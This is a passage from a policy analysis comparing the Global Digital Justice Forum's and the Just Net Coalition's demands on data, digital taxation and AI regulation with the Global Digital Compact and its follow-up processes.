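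Governments have not agreed on how to value the data either. At the Convention on Biological Diversity's October 2026 conference in Armenia, the president asked ministers in the *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)* whether companies should pay on their total revenue or only on products that use sequence data. Charging on total revenue is simpler because no one has to trace which data went into each product, but it is less fair because a company could pay a lot for data that contributed little.

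The president's draft decision, *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (Convention on Biological Diversity), kept the suggested rates and left other ways of charging to a new working group. It allowed early payments only if the fund reached $150 million. Governments in developing countries would share their half mainly according to a biodiversity index, with smaller parts divided equally or by national income. Governments approved all the major texts at the conference, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026).

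Under that formula, nobody has to work out how much each community's data earned. This is practical because databases often lack reliable information on where sequences came from. But a community whose plant led to a profitable drug would have no special claim to the proceeds, which falls short of the Forum's demand that value return to the people who supplied the data.

The fund can pay communities without giving them control over how others collect and use sequence data, and they may want both. In Forest & Finance's *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17* (2026), the CBD Alliance, a network of civil society groups, called for communities to have "a real voice" in how the data is collected and used.

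### A tax instead of voluntary payments

In 2023 the Global Digital Justice Forum asked the UN to introduce a Digital Development Tax on dominant digital companies. The money would come from taxes on the companies' market share and fees on the registries that sell internet domain names. It would go into a democratically run Digital Solidarity Fund to pay for public digital infrastructure in developing countries. The Forum wanted contributions to be compulsory, and the Cali Fund's first two years support that view.

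The Forum did not suggest a rate or say who would collect the tax. The UN cannot tax companies, so governments, including those of the countries where the largest companies are based, would have to agree on the tax and pass it into law. Registries would probably pass some of the fee on to their customers, including small charities and businesses.

The Just Net Coalition's own proposal in 2021 relied more on aid. The coalition wanted at least 10% of official aid to the least developed countries to go to digital infrastructure by 2031, some of it through a new version of the Digital Solidarity Fund that the 2005 Tunis Agenda had envisaged. It cited UNCTAD estimates that 1% to 5% of aid went to digital development. It also supported a UN tax convention to stop multinational companies from avoiding tax. Aid would have been easier to arrange than a new global tax, but donors can cut it at any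 time.

### Artificial intelligence

The Forum applied the precautionary principle from environmental law to AI, under which regulators should act on a risk of serious harm without waiting for full proof. It wanted mandatory assessments of risks to human rights, peace and security at every stage of an AI system's development, before and after release. It asked governments to pass laws on AI accountability and to require foreign companies to comply with transparency rules before selling AI services in the country.

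Repeatedly assessing every AI system would be expensive, and large companies could afford it more easily than the cooperatives and community projects that the Forum wanted to encourage. Reserving stricter rules for riskier uses would reduce the problem, and the Forum's request for separate guidance for each sector would allow this.

The Forum also complained that "an unhelpful long-termism" guided discussion of AI risk. In its view, attention to distant dangers and talk of "ethical AI" had done little about the harm AI was already causing by concentrating power and deepening inequality. It offered no evidence that work on distant risks had displaced work on present ones. Its proposals would help with both, since a regulator that can inspect an AI system for discrimination can also inspect it for dangerous abilities. Binding international rules take years to agree, so negotiators who consider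 only present harms may end up with outdated rules.

To address catastrophic risks, the Forum also asked the UN to speed up binding rules on autonomous weapons and to ban any launch of nuclear weapons that is not under human control.

Certain digital trade agreements stop governments from requiring companies to hand over their source code. The Forum wanted states to reject such clauses because they could prevent regulators from checking how an AI system works. Companies fear that governments would pass their secrets to competitors, and JNC had given them some grounds for this in 2021, when it called for mandatory technology transfer and held up China as a success. Giving regulators confidential access would allow oversight without transferring the technology. Regulators would also learn only part of what they need to know from source code, because a modern AI system's behaviour depends heavily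 on its training.

The Forum proposed new licences for communities whose data goes into AI, modelled on a Māori licence for language data, the Whare Kōrero Kaitiakitanga License. As the Forum described it, anyone who builds a product from the community's data must make the product available to the community and return it to the common pool. Such a licence suits recordings that a known group has collected and still controls. It is much harder to use for text that companies have already copied from millions of websites, where no single group can set the terms.

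### Which demands were already JNC's own?

| Demand in the Forum's 2023 submission | JNC's Manifesto, 2019 | JNC's submission, July 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Community rights over data | Yes, as collective ownership | Mainly as national sovereignty |
| Mandatory data sharing | Yes, where appropriate | No |
| National control of data flows | Yes | Yes |
| Areas closed to data markets | Similar idea | No |
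| Benefit sharing on the Nagoya model | No | No |
| Checks on the digital public goods registry | No | No |
| Digital Solidarity Fund | No | Yes, partly from aid |
| Digital Development Tax | No | No, but a UN tax convention |
| Precautionary principle for AI | Similar idea, not by name | No |
| Ending trade limits on source code disclosure | No | No, but opposed WTO e-commerce talks |
| Community licences for AI | No | No |

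JNC made most of the demands on data before the Forum did, and had already taken them to the UN in a paper for UNCTAD that used the Manifesto's 16 principles (Just Net Coalition, 2020). Neither of JNC's two texts includes the more specific proposals on digital public goods and AI, so JNC shares those only as a member of the Forum.

The Forum's proposal to tax companies across the different layers of internet services may go back to earlier JNC discussions. In March 2019 JNC held a three-day workshop in Bangkok, which CETRI's *The Digital Justice Manifesto* describes as part of the work behind the Manifesto. According to notes published by IT for Change, one group of participants suggested taxing "each layer of exploitation in the digital economy" and mentioned the precautionary principle. These were participants' drafts, and JNC left both the tax and the term "precautionary principle" out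 of the Manifesto it launched that November.

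## How were the drafts and the adopted text judged, and what has come of them?

The Global Digital Justice Forum wanted governments to adopt the Compact, although it objected to much of every draft. It mainly complained that governments agreed on ambitious principles but committed themselves to very little.

### The Forum's objections to Rev 1 and Rev 3

The Global Digital Justice Forum welcomed two additions to the opening part of Rev 1 in its statement of 21 May, *Virtual Consultation on the Global Digital Compact* (2024). Governments now recognised a right to development and the need to tackle concentrated market power.

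The Forum was less happy with the section on human rights. Rev 1 called on companies to uphold the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The Forum pointed out that the draft left out governments' duties to prevent abuses by companies on their territory and to tell companies based there to respect human rights in all their operations. These duties are the first two Guiding Principles, so the Forum was asking governments to repeat what they had already accepted.

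The Forum also worried about two phrases in the section on the digital economy. Governments promised a "non-discriminatory" digital environment, which a foreign company might cite against a poor country that favours its own start-ups. They also promised technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", which lets the owner of a technology refuse. The Forum wanted the text to allow support for young industries, and said technology transfer works only if intellectual property rules are flexible enough for local firms to master the technology.

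According to IT for Change's *Input at the Virtual Consultation on Rev. 3 of the Global Digital Compact* (2024), the Forum's speaker on 22 August listed five gaps in Rev 3: development finance, the environment, data governance, human rights and the WSIS mandate, which she said the draft sidestepped. A week earlier, the Forum had defended Rev 3 to the engineers by arguing that its proposals followed WSIS. The two positions are compatible if the Forum meant that governments had kept the WSIS principles but still had no plan for enhanced cooperation.

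### The September commentary on Rev 4

The longest criticism from JNC's circle appeared in Bot Populi in September 2024, while governments were negotiating Rev 4. IT for Change counts the criticism among its policy analyses, according to a later paper on data governance by its senior staff Gurumurthy and Chami (2024).

The commentary objected to Rev 4's reliance on private investment for digital infrastructure in poorer countries, drawing mainly on evidence about mobile internet. It cited 2023 research by GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body, which found that 5% of the world's population had no mobile broadband coverage, while 38% had coverage but did not use it. In Africa, the number of people who had coverage but did not use it grew between 2014 and 2020, even as networks expanded. The commentary attributed this mainly to cost. More than half the countries in sub-Saharan Africa had missed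 the UN target of making a gigabyte of data available for less than 2% of average monthly income.

These figures show that building networks is not enough to get people online, which would be equally true of public networks. In Kyoto, Alison Gillwald of Research ICT Africa had said that her organisation's surveys pointed to education and income as the main barriers, according to the IGF's transcript. Public money would probably achieve more by lowering prices or paying for education than by replacing private investment in phone masts.

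The writers had a better case on AI, because few organisations in poorer countries can afford the computing power. They described Meta's release of a model that translated 200 languages, 54 of them African. It had many faults in Amharic, Tigrinya and two dialects of Twi, and the local organisations Ghana NLP and Lesan translated these languages better. According to the writers, investors still abandoned local businesses. The writers proposed a publicly funded international institute modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, with its own computers for developing AI models in the public interest.

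They also thought the human rights section was too narrow. In paragraph 22 of Rev 4, governments promised to protect the users of technology from abuse and discrimination. This left out workers in countries such as India and Kenya who label data for AI companies without a guaranteed minimum wage, and the environmental damage from data centres and chip factories. The writers wanted commitments on both, and on everyone's right to share in the benefits of science. The Compact's principles already covered economic and social rights, but the writers wanted governments to commit to acting on them.

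### The dispute over interoperability

Two computer systems are interoperable if they can exchange data, which requires common formats and protocols. For example, if two hospitals record blood pressure in the same way, a doctor at one can use a file from the other. The writers accepted that interoperability is necessary and useful.

In the Compact, governments also aimed for interoperable data *governance*, meaning that one country's rules on data should work with another's. The writers argued that governments were presenting a political project as a technical one. Data governance covers the rules for handling data, consumer rights, and the institutions that supervise and enforce them. For example, two hospitals can share a file format even if their countries disagree about whether an insurer may buy the file.

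The simplest way to connect different national rules is to agree on a minimum standard and let data move freely between the countries that meet it. The writers objected that countries might settle on the weakest standard everyone would accept, and that such standards usually cover only privacy and consumer protection and ignore who profits when data crosses a border. Countries that lack the means to turn data into products gain little from the exchange. Governments also have different values, and the writers cited an UNCTAD survey showing that G20 countries define sensitive data very differently. They concluded that each country should decide, sector by sector, which data flows are in its interest.

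Shamika Sirimanne, then UNCTAD's director for technology and logistics, had made the opposite case in Kyoto in October 2023. She said China had a state-led system of data governance, the United States had one led by private companies, and the European Union had a "more human-centric" one. She thought all three would keep their systems, because each system depended on its own political and development aims. But international trade needs data to cross borders, so she concluded that governments had to make the systems work together. She also said rapid data sharing across borders had made the Covid-19 vaccines possible.

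The two sides agreed that data rules reflect political choices and that a single world system is unrealistic. They differed on what would happen when unequal countries connected their systems. A Ghanaian company that wants to process European customers' data must meet EU standards, while the EU does not have to change anything for Ghana. Interoperability can therefore push weaker countries into copying the rules of stronger ones, as the writers feared. But if Ghana refuses, its companies lose European customers and still lack the computing power to make much use of their own data. Small countries would probably do better to negotiate as a regional group.

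Gurumurthy later took a position closer to Sirimanne's. In *Why a cross-track approach is necessary*, Gurumurthy (2026) wrote that the debate had moved from whether interoperability mattered to whether it should be an aim in itself or a tool for particular purposes. She proposed "bounded openness", under which systems can exchange data but the law limits who may reuse it and for what purpose. She cited as a model the African Union's data policy framework, which supports regional data flows while respecting national sovereignty.

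### The adopted text and the Forum's demands

The table compares six of the Forum's main demands from April 2023 with the Compact that governments adopted in the UN General Assembly's *The Pact for the Future* (2024).

| Demand | Result | What governments agreed |
|---|---|---|
| A UN process to deliver enhanced cooperation | Partly met | They reaffirmed the WSIS provisions on it but started no process (paragraph 27) |
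| A Digital Development Tax | Absent | They promised "innovative and blended" finance for connectivity (paragraph 11(b)) |
| A binding framework on digital human rights | Absent | They made non-binding commitments and called on companies to respect rights (paragraphs 22–25) |
| National control of data flows | Partly met | They supported data flows "with trust" that respect applicable laws (paragraph 46) |
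| Sharing the benefits of data | Partly met | They made it a possible topic for a new working group (paragraph 48) |
| Mandatory risk assessments for AI systems | Absent | They agreed to set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue, without regulatory powers (paragraph 56) |

The Forum did not get any of these demands in full, and its partial successes were modest. Governments conceded little by mentioning enhanced cooperation again, because it had been in UN texts since 2005, and on benefit sharing they agreed only to further discussion.

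Some commitments also became weaker during the negotiations. The adopted text omits two targets that were in Rev 1, the United Nations draft of May 2024. One was to bring the cost of basic broadband below 2% of the average income of the poorest 40% of each country's population, and the other was to make telecoms infrastructure and mobile devices net-zero.

### Reactions to the Compact

ETC Group, which belongs to both JNC and the Forum, gave one of the harshest verdicts two days before the adoption. Its *Corporate Capture of the UN Summit of the Future* (2024) said that technology companies were using the summit to present themselves as saviours while the final text hid their effect on the environment. It complained that negotiators had removed or weakened references to environmental costs with each revision, and the loss of the net-zero target supports this. But ETC Group went too far in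 calling the text "devoid of any effective reference" to environmental dangers, since governments still undertook to minimise digital technologies' environmental harm. ETC Group was right that governments set no measurable limit on that harm.

A second commentary in Bot Populi, published after the adoption, was more pragmatic. Its writers would have liked better human rights safeguards, a bolder approach to data and much more time for debate, perhaps a third phase of WSIS. But they thought regulation could not wait, and wanted civil society to plan together how to use the Compact "with all its imperfections".

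Their plan first asked campaigners to demand that rich donor countries meet the UN aid target of 0.7% of national income, with part of the money reserved for digital infrastructure outside the market. Those countries gave 0.37% in 2023. On data, they wanted "data justice" to replace interoperability as the guiding idea, and they wanted safeguards against corporate capture of the new working group. On AI, they called for a UN Human Rights Council resolution and for new rights, such as a right for workers to know how algorithms manage them.

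JNC is not known to have given its own verdict on the adopted text. One of its members, the Digital Empowerment Foundation, signed a more favourable joint statement with 21 other organisations and two academics or policy specialists. In ARTICLE 19's *UN: Global Digital Compact must build a truly collaborative digital future*, the signatories welcomed the Compact's adoption, its use of human rights law and its support for the multistakeholder model. They regretted the weak treatment of gender and the environment, and said the negotiations had lacked transparency and serious engagement with civil society.

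They also criticised the promise to "refrain from" internet shutdowns, because earlier UN resolutions had condemned shutdowns outright. The adopted text omitted the principles of legality, necessity and proportionality, which Rev 1 had applied to any restrictions. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and communications companies, also called the weaker language on shutdowns and human rights "regrettable" and blamed the limits of government-led policy. This is awkward for the Forum, which wanted governments to have the final say partly to protect the public.

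On data, however, CCIA's response supports the Forum's suspicions. CCIA praised the Compact's planned dialogue on cross-border data flows and described the ability to move data as critical to trade. Bot Populi's writers had warned that companies would benefit most from this approach.

Specialists outside the Forum also disagreed about what the Compact would do. In *Reactions to the Adoption of the UN Global Digital Compact* (Hendrix, 2024), Gillwald said that negotiators had eroded the principles of equity and the commitments to fund poorer countries, except on AI. She still called the Compact "our only hope" of mobilising the cooperation needed to reduce digital inequality. Konstantinos Komaitis of the Atlantic Council thought it weak and vague, and feared that its new bodies would move internet debates deeper into the UN, where non-governmental groups might have less say.

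Jan Rydzak of the World Benchmarking Alliance, which ranks companies on their social impact, counted ten requests to technology companies in the text. He thought most were laudable and would help campaigners put pressure on companies. But he objected to the request that the industry help develop its own accountability frameworks, which looked to him like an invitation to self-regulation. His objection is close to JNC's old complaint about companies writing the rules that bind them.

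### The working group on data governance

The UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development set up the data governance working group in 2025 with 27 governments and 27 non-governmental members. According to Digital Watch's *UN CSTD WG on data governance*, the non-governmental members include eight each from business and civil society, seven from academia and four from the technical community. Gurumurthy is a member, according to IT for Change's *Submissions to the UN CSTD Working Group on Data Governance*. The group can only recommend policy.

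At the first meeting, in May 2025, the United States argued that governments should manage data nationally, in keeping with state sovereignty, and that the group should share information and build skills instead of writing universal principles. The Forum also defends national sovereignty over data, but it wants international rules to help poorer countries exercise it. The United States also opposed mentioning the Sustainable Development Goals in the group's terms of reference, and wanted to require consensus even on summaries of members' disagreements. In July, the members agreed as a compromise that the chair will describe their different views in a note when they cannot agree.

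In her January 2026 submission, Gurumurthy argued that privacy and consent are not sufficient protection and that societies have collective rights in data. She proposed that communities be able to opt out of datasets and that governments narrow trade-secret protection for datasets. She cited Iran's view that societies have such rights, along with similar arguments about Indigenous communities from the Latin American group Derechos Digitales. Although a community that controls its own data may be protecting itself from the state, a government that claims data for "society" may be seeking control over its citizens.

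Some of the Forum's concerns have reached the group's working papers. A summary of 31 contributions on interoperability warned that interoperability could lower data protection standards and strengthen dominant companies, and described ways to cooperate without making all rules the same. Because the summary drew on many contributors, these points cannot be credited to the Forum's circle alone.

The work has taken longer than planned. The original timetable had six meetings, ending in April 2026, but UNCTAD scheduled an eighth for 4 and 5 November to continue preparing the progress report for the General Assembly's 81st session, which runs until September 2027. The group already has a first draft. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data quoted its call for coordinated governance of data and AI, because AI systems depend on the quality and origin of their data. The Forum had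 asked for this link between data and AI governance in its comments on Rev 1.

### AI, WSIS+20 and the 2027 review

The two AI bodies have moved faster. Schoemaker (2026) reported in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* that the scientific panel had delivered its first report and that governments had held the first global dialogue in July 2026. Uruguay's representative, speaking there for the G77 and China, said the next digital divide would be about the capacity to shape technology. The Forum's circle had made much the same point about AI infrastructure. But the dialogue's chairs made interoperability a central theme, an emphasis Bot Populi's writers had hoped to avoid in the talks on data.

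Funding is still uncertain. The UN has proposed a $3 billion Global Fund for AI, and Bot Populi had called for new public revenue, such as a digital tax, to pay for a fund like this. In the Compact, governments asked only for voluntary funding options, the approach that has left the Cali Fund almost empty.

The Forum also took part in WSIS+20, the twenty-year review of WSIS. In *Input from the Global Digital Justice Forum*, Sanjay (2025) told a UN consultation in July 2025 that digital inequality had deepened since the summit, and that a handful of countries, above all the United States, held most of the computing power for AI. In a call to action published by APC, the Forum blamed both corporate dominance and state control for the departure from the summit's ideals. This was more balanced than its argument with the engineers, which had concentrated on the failures of the market.

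In the review's outcome document, the UN General Assembly recognised that governments and other groups from many developing countries lack the money, expertise and institutions to participate fully in digital policy-making, which matches the Forum's diagnosis. But the Assembly also made the IGF permanent and reaffirmed the multistakeholder approach, leaving the Forum without the separate intergovernmental mechanism it had sought.

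Governments will review the Compact in 2027. Schoemaker, of the United Nations University, argues that the result depends on how broadly they define the review. A narrow review would only check progress on the Compact's paragraphs, while a broad one could also examine the many digital agreements that governments have made outside the UN. Members of those agreements choose who may join, and poorer countries often have to accept terms set by others. He also wants the UN to pay for experts and travel for delegations that cannot afford them, so that they can use their right to participate.
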